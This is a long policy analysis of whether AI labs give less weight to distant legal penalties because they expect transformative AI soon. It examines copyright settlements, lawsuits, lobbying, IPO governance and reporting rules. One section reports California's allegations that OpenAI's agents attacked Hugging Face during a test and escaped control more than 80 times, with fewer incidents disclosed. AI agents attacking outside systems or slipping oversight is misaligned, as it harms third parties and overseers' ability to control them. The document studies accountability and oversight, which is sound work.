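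If "perhaps in the coming decade" meant a median of ten years, timelines could have made only a small difference. The settlement came four years and two months after the Library Genesis download. With a carry-over (κ) of 0, a penalty that far off has a weight of 0.49 for a lab with a ten-year forecast and 0.57 for one with a twenty-year forecast. The shorter forecast lowers the weight by about 13 per cent, which would change only a very close decision.

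The company's size probably mattered more. By the middle of 2021 Anthropic had raised about $124 million, while damages of $750 for each work in the settlement would have come to $362 million. It could not lose more than it had. If it failed, authors could win little, and if it succeeded, it could easily pay. It succeeded, and Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports a value a thousand times the settlement. Schmidt gave the Stanford students the same reasoning, which does not depend on when transformative AI arrives. Meta also took books from Library Genesis, while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly dismissing predictions of imminent human-level AI.

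Anthropic's later conduct fits the hypothesis even less well. Its leaders thought transformative AI was closer in 2024 than they had in 2021, yet the company had started buying books. By then it was also richer and better known, and authors had begun suing other labs, so it had more to lose and more reason to expect a suit.

The decision to settle is more revealing than the downloads because it came after Anthropic told the US government, in March 2025, that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A company that thought courts would soon lose their force should have tried to delay. Suppose Anthropic had an even chance of losing $10 billion and could have delayed payment for four years by appealing. With a two-year median forecast, κ at 0 and the usual 10 per cent discount rate, that risk counts as about $840 million, so Anthropic should have refused to pay $1.5 billion. With κ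 at 1, the risk counts as about $3.4 billion, and settling makes sense.

Anthropic settled while the appeals court was still considering its challenge to the class action. This is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, though more immediate pressures could also explain the settlement. The trial was due that December, and a huge verdict would have frightened investors at once, just as the company was raising $13 billion. Appealing the verdict would also have cost money, because a defendant who appeals usually has to post a bond for the judgment.

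### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. California sued on 16 November over the July security test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

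OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. A spokesman said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

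California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. In a 2022 case about misleading material on pelvic implants, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order. A judge can order those changes long before any money is due, so the order could restrain even a lab that gave no weight to a payment in 2030.

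The suit came four months after the attack, while the Raine family sued fifteen months after GPT-4o's release. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. State attorneys general can evidently act much faster than injured families, who may not learn for a long time that a product contributed to their loss.

So far the suit is better evidence of what OpenAI risks than of how it weighed that risk beforehand. Isolating the test better would probably have cost very little compared with even a modest penalty. If OpenAI never thought about the danger, it was careless, which is different from considering a lawsuit and dismissing it because it would come late.

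One allegation does bear on what OpenAI feared. California says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Perhaps the undisclosed incidents were trivial. If they were not, OpenAI expected the public's reaction to hurt it, and it also took seriously the state's power to demand answers. But both could have hurt the company within weeks, so the allegation doesn't show how much weight it gave to later accountability.

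### Lobbying and elections

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, although it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is much larger:

| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | Leading the Future, a group of political action committees | $25 million in 2025 | Light federal rules in place of separate state laws |
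| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates who favour stronger safeguards on AI |
| Meta | Its own political committees | $65 million planned for state races in 2026 | State legislators friendly to the AI industry |

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future their own money, not OpenAI's. The group's other main backer was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group first targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who said that technology companies lobby against what they support in public. Bores had sponsored a state law on AI safety.

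Donors seldom pay to influence a legislature that they expect to become powerless. The spending therefore suggests that labs and their leaders expect politics to keep mattering, but it doesn't show for how long. Members of the U.S. House elected in November 2026 will serve from January 2027 to January 2029. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A donor who shared that forecast and cared about nothing after it would still want friendly representatives for the first half of their term.

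Suppose a new law would cost a lab $1 billion a year from now on. The table shows what preventing the law would be worth today if κ is 0.

| Median forecast | Costs in the first two years | All later costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $1.75 billion | $5.67 billion | $7.43 billion |
| 3 years | $1.46 billion | $1.56 billion | $3.02 billion |

The lab with the three-year forecast would pay less than half as much as the other lab to prevent the law for good, but 83 per cent as much to delay it for two years. Either sum is far more than labs spend on politics, so the amount a lab spends can't show which forecast it holds. A $20 million donation that lowered the chance of the law by one percentage point would be worth making for both labs.

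The aims of a lab's political spending are better evidence of its time horizon than the amount. A lab that cared only about the next two years would concentrate on House races and on delaying laws, and would spend little on a rule that took effect in 2032. Spending on senators, who serve six years, or on judges and lasting constitutional limits would be better evidence of a longer view. Even that would be ambiguous if the lab wanted allies in office when transformative AI arrived, because officials might then decide who controls it. Political support could then be worth more after the transition begins than before, with κ above 1.

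Anthropic's donation also differs from the Brockmans' because it is meant to elect people who would regulate the donor. Amodei worried in his June essay that early policy measures were at least a year behind AI's progress, and a company with that view might well spend money to get rules passed sooner. Anthropic might also gain if stricter rules cost its rivals more, since it already runs most of the required tests. Neither motive implies that Anthropic gives little weight to later accountability.

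### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic accepted a political penalty it could have avoided. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it until the afternoon of 27 February to drop these exceptions.

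Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract, because defence contractors and other customers might leave too.

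This happened three days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that acting alone would achieve little. Here it did act alone, and a rival immediately took its place. It is hard to explain both decisions by a single attitude to penalties. Anthropic may have thought that a pause would threaten its survival but that losing government business would not. It may also have expected the refusal to win customers and please its staff, some of whom might have resigned if it had given in.

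The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a heavy loss for a principle, or for a reputation it expects to be useful later. A lab that didn't care about its standing after 2028 would have found the department's terms easier to accept. But the dispute can't show how Anthropic weighs late penalties, because the punishment came on the same day.

Anthropic also relied on the courts, suing the government on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. A company that sues the government must think the government will obey a judge, at least for now. The political break didn't last either. On 29 September Amodei stood with other AI executives outside the White House while Trump briefed the press on a meeting about AI.

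### OpenAI stays private

In September 2026 Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public that year. He did not stress that the New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards waiting until 2027, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). SpaceX had just listed, and its shares had jumped and then fallen sharply. War with Iran had also unsettled the markets. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary financial reason to wait before safety became its public reason.

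Altman's explanation to Fortune was that OpenAI had to be able to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If he meant this, he thought public shareholders could have pushed OpenAI towards haste, and he was prepared to do without their money for a while to avoid that pressure. Ma reports that a listing could have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion. At that valuation, selling the same fraction of the company as Anthropic later did, about 5 per cent, would have raised roughly $54 billion.

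Shareholders' reactions, however, are poor evidence of how a lab treats distant penalties, because shareholders can sell on the day they hear bad news. Staying private removes the pressure for profit, but it also removes one form of accountability for safety, since a listed company must regularly disclose its risks and investors can sue if it hides them.

### Anthropic goes public and keeps control

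Anthropic made the opposite decision and went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But its founders gave the new shareholders almost no say.

The filing of 26 October created five classes of stock, three of which carry votes that matter here, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

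- The public buys Class A shares, which together can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the vote.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything. A company that belongs to seven of the co-founders holds it. It lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who use it to elect most of the board. It has no end date.

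The filing warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The trust formally has more power than they do, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as they stay.

Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4 per cent of the company, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. At the listing's value of $1.5 trillion, each would give away about $17 billion and keep $4 billion. The pledge does not reduce the founders' power, because they could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still keep their say over the Class F vote. People who expected AI to make money less important and control more important might choose this arrangement, but so might generous people who thought they were the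 best judges of how to run the company.

Founder control means that Anthropic's leaders will answer less to shareholders, but not necessarily that they care less about answering to anyone later. They gained this control by changing the rules, which is worth the effort only if the rules will hold. A vote that lasts as long as three founders remain, and a trust that lasts indefinitely, would be of little use to someone who expected company law to fail in 2028. However, lawyers may have written these terms without thinking about AI.

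Founders who don't expect transformative AI soon want the same protection. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Zuckerberg has controlled Meta through such a structure since it went public in 2012.

The listing also exposed Anthropic to a new legal risk. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a false statement in such a filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them, generally for up to three years. Anthropic received $81.3 billion immediately, while the risk of these lawsuits lasts until late 2029. That exchange would have appealed to a lab that gave less weight to later lawsuits, but also to nearly any company that needed this much capital. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and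 infrastructure at $417 billion.

Shareholders with little power can also leave a lab freer to be careful. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, and investors who disliked the decision could have done nothing except sell their shares.

### The cases side by side

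In the table, delay is the time from the lab's conduct to the penalty, and the last column shows how far each case supports the hypothesis.

| Case | Delay | Amount at stake | Direction of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic downloads pirated books, 2021–22 | Two to three years to the suit, three to four to the settlement | $96 million to $72 billion; Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion | Hardly any support: a small start-up with long timelines had the same reasons |
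| Anthropic settles, 2025 | Months to a trial, perhaps years to a final judgment | $1.5 billion | Against the strongest form, unless fear of the trial and of investors explains it |
| California sues OpenAI, 2026 | Four months to the suit, probably years to a judgment | $2,500 per violation, profits and court-ordered changes | Unclear: carelessness would explain the conduct equally well |
| Labs and their leaders spend on politics, 2025–26 | Months to two years | About $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic on lobbying in 2025; $20 million to $65 million per donor on elections | Against the idea that politics no longer matters to them, but silent on the years after 2028 |
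| Anthropic defies the Defense Department, 2026 | Hours | A contract of up to $200 million and perhaps billions in other revenue | Slightly against: Anthropic paid early for a reputation that may be useful later |
| OpenAI postpones its listing, 2026 | Days, once a company is listed | Perhaps $54 billion in new capital | Slightly against: Altman expected shareholders to have real influence |
| Anthropic lists under founder control, 2026 | Days for the share price, up to three years for investors' suits | $81.3 billion raised | Unclear: the founders answer to fewer people, but rely on company law to last |

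## Telling the effect of timelines from competition, money and politics

Most of what labs have done so far has an explanation that doesn't involve timelines. A lab that rushes a release or breaks a promise may have a rival close behind, be short of money, be following the habits of start-ups, or expect a friendly government to leave it alone. Its leaders may also believe that their work is worth the penalty. Each of these explanations predicts something that discounting later accountability does not.

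### Five other explanations

Labs mention competition most often. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to go first without some assurance about the other. If competition drives a lab, its conduct should depend on its lead over rivals, regardless of when it expects AGI. Semafor reported that in early 2026 Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Hassabis expected AGI later than Amodei did, so their agreement fits competition better than discounting.

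A lab that needs capital is likely to take the most risks before it raises money and fewer afterwards, and to avoid anything that frightens investors. Martin points out that AI stocks fell after the chief executives called for slower development in September 2026, which gave companies preparing to list their shares a reason not to follow their chief executives' advice.

A lab that is short of money can give later penalties as little weight as a lab that expects transformative AI soon. Suppose penalties vanish when transformative AI arrives (κ is 0). A start-up that must earn 40 per cent a year on its money and has a 20-year median forecast gives a penalty four years away a weight of 0.18. A richer lab that discounts at 10 per cent and has a three-year forecast gives the same penalty a weight of 0.27. Researchers can tell the two causes apart when the start-up raises money, because its concern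 about later penalties should then recover if lack of money was the cause.

If labs neglect later accountability out of start-up habit, as in Schmidt's advice to hire lawyers after an app succeeds, then young companies outside AI should do the same, and labs should become more careful as they grow and have more to lose. If labs neglect it because they expect transformative AI soon, they should instead have become less careful over the years in which they grew, because their leaders' expected dates for transformative AI came closer during that time.

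Politics can make a penalty less likely, however soon it would come due. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the US government under both Biden and Trump became the labs' "chief enabler" through investment, executive power and a failure to regulate. If a lab relies on this support, its conduct should change after elections. The lab should also fear a European fine more than an American one of the same size if Europe is more likely to collect. Discounting for delay would not produce this difference if both fines were due on the same day.

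Finally, leaders may believe that their mission justifies risking penalties. Amodei argues that a careful company can pull others towards better practices, especially if it leads the field, although he admits that being ahead also speeds the field up. Someone who reasons this way should be willing to accept even an immediate penalty, but only for conduct that serves the mission. A lab that gives less weight to later penalties should also be willing to risk them for ordinary profit.

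### Four tests

If a lab discounts later penalties because it expects transformative AI, four things should be true:

1. Late penalties lose more weight than early ones.
2. People and labs with shorter timelines show this more.
3. The effect grows when a lab's timeline shortens, and fades when its predicted dates slip.
4. The effect shrinks when someone moves a penalty forward.

All four follow from the formula for delayed penalties whenever κ is below 1. The table gives the weights for κ = 0 and a discount rate of 10 per cent.

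| Median forecast | Penalty in six months | Penalty in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 10 years | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 3 years | 0.85 | 0.27 |

Compared with a 20-year forecast, a three-year forecast reduces the weight a lab gives the early penalty by 9 per cent and the late penalty by 54 per cent. A lab whose forecast falls from ten years to three would roughly halve the weight it gives the late penalty and hardly change the weight it gives the early one. If a court then brought the late judgment forward to six months, the weight of that penalty would triple for the lab with the three-year forecast but rise by only 60 per cent for the lab with the 20-year forecast.

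The other explanations would pass some of these tests too.

| Explanation | Late penalties lose more weight | Stronger with shorter timelines | Grows as timelines shorten | Shrinks if the penalty comes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition | No | No | Only if the race tightens too | No |
| Need for capital | Yes | No | No, it follows the lab's finances | Yes |
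| Start-up habit | Yes | No | No, it fades as the lab grows | Yes |
| Political climate | No | No | No, it follows elections | No |
| Mission | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

The "perhaps" is needed because a leader who thinks the decisive years have begun may value the mission more. A mission-driven start-up that is short of money could therefore pass all four tests even if its expectations about AI did not lead it to discount anything. The best evidence would be a case where a penalty takes effect sooner and labs with short timelines become more careful by a larger margin than labs with long timelines and similar finances.

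### The tests applied to three cases

In this table, "supported" means that the facts point in the direction discounting predicts, even if another explanation fits them equally well.

| Test | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 2026 | Anthropic downloads pirated books, 2021–22 | Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late penalties lose more weight | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
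| Stronger with shorter timelines | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown |
| Grows as timelines shorten | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Shrinks if the penalty comes sooner | Unknown | Supported | Unknown |

Testing whether labs discount later penalties more heavily requires two penalties that differ only in timing, and none of the cases has such a pair. The closest is Anthropic's pledge. When Anthropic loosened this voluntary policy, it kept meeting legal requirements in places such as California through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A government could enforce those requirements, while breaking the pledge might have led only to a loss of trust years later. But legal penalties are also more certain than a loss of trust, so the delay may have played no part in the decision.

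The book downloads count as contradicted because Meta also downloaded books, even though its chief AI scientist had a long timeline. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, according to Publishers Weekly, but talks with publishers stalled in spring 2023 and Zuckerberg approved the use of unlicensed books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) explains that Meta gave up on licences because they were harder to get than it had expected. Meta could easily have paid for them, whereas Anthropic had little money when it downloaded its books.

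The judge in Meta's case thought the problem extended beyond Meta. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), he wrote that companies were racing to develop generative AI and had been "unable to resist the temptation" to use copyrighted material. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because Zuckerberg made Meta's decision and may have disagreed with his chief scientist about timelines.

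For the pledge and the delay, there is no similar lab with a longer timeline to compare with Anthropic. The July statement by lab employees suggests that people with short timelines can favour restraint. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded within about a week with draft rules for slowing American labs. But nobody knows when the employees who didn't sign the statement expect transformative AI, and they may expect it just as soon.

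Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge weakly supports the prediction that the effect grows as timelines shorten. Its leaders thought they had less time left before transformative AI when they dropped the pledge than when they made it, but rivals, politics and the growing chance of having to pause could explain the change equally well. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred the new, more flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he won't be able to resist the Sirens. A pledge to pause has the same purpose, so it is most useful near the expected arrival of transformative AI, when a lab is most tempted to drop it.

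Anthropic became more careful about how it acquired books as the date its leaders expected transformative AI approached, which is what the start-up habit explanation predicts, but it did not spend lavishly. In spring 2024 its new head of book acquisition wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. His team instead bought printed books, often second-hand, which reduced the company's legal risk and avoided a negotiation with publishers.

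The pretraining delay contradicts the same prediction more directly, because Amodei had given faster progress as his first reason for slowing down. But a leader who no longer cared about courts could still want the delay for fear of a disaster. The delay therefore counts against the idea that a shorter timeline makes a lab careless, but it doesn't show how much weight Amodei gives to a verdict in 2031.

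Anthropic's switch to buying books is the clearest case for checking whether a nearer penalty changes what a lab does, but it doesn't separate the penalty's timing from its likelihood. Anthropic switched after authors had begun suing other labs, which made a suit against Anthropic look closer and also made a penalty more likely. A company that gave later penalties full weight would have responded to the higher likelihood alone.

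When Anthropic announced the delay, investors and legislators would also soon be able to hold it to account. As Lotz points out, the company had just listed its shares, and power in Washington was about to shift. But the listing also meant that Anthropic could better afford to be careful, and it may not have given up much by delaying. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price the week before and rose on the news. Nothing on record shows which of these considerations, if any, influenced the decision.

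### Whether labs predict AGI because it suits them

So far the argument has assumed that a lab's beliefs about timelines shape its conduct. The AI Now Institute and Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch give reasons to think that a lab may instead start out wanting to avoid accountability, and talk about imminent AGI because that helps it do so.

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It attributes to Schmidt roughly the argument that if AGI will solve climate change, nobody need worry much about the emissions of the data centres that produce it. Predictions of AGI also keep investment flowing and give governments an excuse to do nothing, because the race seems to have its own momentum. Loi and colleagues add that a company can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding answering for present harms, such as chatbots that manipulate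 their users' emotions.

Interests could shape a leader's stated timeline in two ways. A leader might publicly predict AGI in 2028 but privately expect it in 2045. That leader would have no reason to discount a verdict in 2031, and would try to weaken the court or the law instead. Alternatively, a leader might come to believe that AGI is near because the belief is convenient. That leader would really discount the verdict, but because of a belief their interests had produced.

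The AI Now Institute gives grounds for suspicion about lab leaders' timelines by citing a survey from early 2025, in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then. Lab leaders also have innocent reasons to expect AGI sooner than other researchers do. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a lab, and once there they see new models before the public does.

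The best reply is that many insiders took AGI seriously before there was much money in it. Amodei began working on AI in 2014 and on its risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which the AI Now Institute itself quotes, said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit or damage society. OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell. But the announcement also said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The early record shows that these people sincerely thought AGI would matter, but it is much weaker evidence that they sincerely think it is two years away.

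Some insiders have also been willing to lose money for their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) He expected AGI within a few years, yet he still put the freedom to hold a lab to account above that money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, although Mowshowitz finds its record mixed. However, people who make the largest sacrifices tend to leave, so their sincerity is only indirect evidence about the leaders who stay.

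If talk of AGI is meant to deflect accountability, it has worked badly recently. The warnings of September 2026 pushed AI stocks down and increased the demand for new laws. The AI Now Institute would reply that warnings also help the industry by making its products seem all-powerful. That may be true, but if reassuring investors and alarming them both count as self-interest, no public statement could be evidence against the theory that talk of AGI is self-interested.

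Comparing what leaders tell different audiences is a better test. If they predict AGI soon because it is convenient, they should give investors and legislators earlier dates than they give in court, and the forecast should affect their speeches more than their budgets. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the host asked Amodei whether Anthropic was underinvesting in computing power, given its timelines. A company that buys less than its forecast implies may not believe the forecast, or it may be protecting itself from bankruptcy in case AGI arrives a year or two later than forecast.

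Convenience therefore seems unlikely to explain why lab leaders believe in AGI, but it may well affect the dates they announce. Anyone applying the four tests should use private forecasts where possible, because otherwise a lab that announces early dates to avoid regulation will look like one that gives less weight to later accountability.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be an internal memo that includes an estimate of a legal risk and the expected date of the penalty. If the same lawyers gave less weight to a 2031 judgment after the lab began to expect transformative AI sooner, and the estimated chance of losing had not changed, that would be strong evidence of discounting. Meta's lawyers wrote a "Legal Risk" section for an internal memo that came up in the authors' suit, but the public version is redacted. In another message from that case, which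 is public, a Meta employee worried that press coverage of pirated data might weaken the company's position with regulators, a penalty Meta could have faced within months.

Lawsuits can force labs to hand over such documents, but often not the most useful ones. People discuss future penalties mostly with their lawyers, and the law protects those conversations more than any others. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting books from Library Genesis, because they might show that it had knowingly broken the law (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)). Two months later another judge said the messages might be confidential after all (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026)). Settlements also end disclosure early. Anthropic handed over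 a spreadsheet of its training data, took it back, and settled within months.

Labs' own safety reports are a poor substitute. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since let in outside evaluators, who could see more if their access included the forecasts and risk estimates that executives use to make decisions.

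A confidential survey of lab employees would not have to wait for a lawsuit. Researchers could ask each person when they expect transformative AI, and then how much their lab should spend to avoid a court judgment due in six months and an identical one due in four years. The comparison that matters is the value of the late judgment as a share of the early one:

| Carry-over (κ) | Three-year forecast | 20-year forecast | Gap |
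|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 62% | 31 points |
| 0.8 | 63% | 69% | 6 points |

If individual answers varied by about 30 points around the average, 15 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the larger gap. Detecting the smaller one would take more than 450 in each. That many lab employees signed the July statement, but few of them are likely to have a 20-year forecast. Researchers might therefore have to compare three-year forecasts with eight- or ten-year ones, which would require an even larger sample.

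The survey should also ask how close people think their rivals are, how many shares they own, how likely they think a penalty is and how much good they think their lab does. Researchers could then compare people who have different timelines but give similar answers to the other questions. They would also need answers from executives and board members, who decide whether to release a model and have the most reason to be careful about what they write down.

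## Making penalties arrive while they still count

If labs give less weight to late penalties, the remedy is to impose penalties sooner. Take a lab with a three-year median forecast for transformative AI, a 10 per cent discount rate and a carry-over (κ) of 0, so penalties vanish when transformative AI arrives. Moving a penalty from four years away to three months away raises its weight from 0.27 to 0.92 under the earlier formula. An expected judgment of $500 million would then count as $460 million instead of $133 million, and the lab would no longer skip its tests for a gain of $200 million.

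| Delay | What happens after about that long | Weight, median 3 years | Weight, median 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A lab in California must report an imminent danger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 days | It must report other serious incidents | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 months | A quarterly audit ends | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 18 months | Most rules in the proposed SAFE AI Act would start, if it passed today | 0.61 | 0.82 |
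| 4 years | A court gives judgment | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Earlier penalties would help even if labs expected courts to work just as well after transformative AI (κ = 1). In that case, the same move raises the weight from 0.67 to 0.98 whatever the forecast. Legislators therefore don't need to know whether labs discount later accountability before speeding it up. But earlier penalties don't deter a lab that cannot pay, and they do little to deter one that thinks the prize is worth the penalty.

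### What is law and what is only proposed

American law on the most capable models relies mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Both require labs to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law that also requires annual independent audits.

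The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the companies that make them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

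| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Penalty or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act, European Union | In force for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; report serious incidents | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
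| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Assessment by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs, safety standards, possible limits on growth in capabilities | Emergency halts almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

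A three-year forecast implies a 29 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within 18 months. The SAFE AI Act is the toughest of the three bills, but even if Congress passed it immediately, most of its provisions might take effect too late to restrain a lab with that forecast.

### Approval and inspection

Short timelines do not weaken a requirement for approval before release, such as the MONITOR Act's, because a lab that skipped its tests could not sell the model.

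OpenAI provides some evidence that such a gate can delay a release. Its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, or for how long.

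But approval before release can miss the most dangerous period. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. A lab with a short timeline might accept slow approval for the public version of a model while using it internally to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act is meant to prevent this by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

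Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that release tests can work at all, because the risks are so broad, people can use one model in so many ways, and the technology changes so fast. He sees more merit in supervising labs like banks, whose examiners stay in constant contact with them and can demand changes privately. But he points out that banks obey examiners because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas a lab could move abroad or publish its model. Labs do depend on American data centres, customers and staff, though, and a lab that expects transformative AI in three years would be especially reluctant to lose one of those years to relocating.

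For now, inspection in the United States is largely voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses the deadline will owe no penalty, though it will be embarrassed within days.

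In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter saying that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asking for compulsory audits by independent bodies. Independence matters because an auditor whom the lab chooses and pays can lose the client by writing a harsh report. If this pressure undermines audits, labs will replace critical auditors, and auditors will rarely delay a release or find anything the lab hasn't already admitted.

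Labs also help write the rules that would bind them. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Four months earlier Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that fail safety tests. If Hashim is right, a lab can favour early checks in general and still weaken the particular ones Congress might adopt.

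### Reporting deadlines

Under SB 53, labs must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York will allow 72 hours. These reports can draw scrutiny from investigators, journalists and investors within weeks instead of years, though a report is not itself a penalty.

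Whether a lab reports an incident depends on the fine and on its chance of hiding the incident. Suppose a report would cost the lab $50 million in lost business. If the lab stays silent, the state has a 50 per cent chance of finding out anyway, in which case the lab loses the $50 million and pays a $1 million fine. Silence costs $25.5 million on average, so the lab doesn't report. Even if the chance of discovery were 90 per cent, silence would cost only $45.9 million. If the fine were also raised to $10 million, silence would cost $54 million, and the lab would report.

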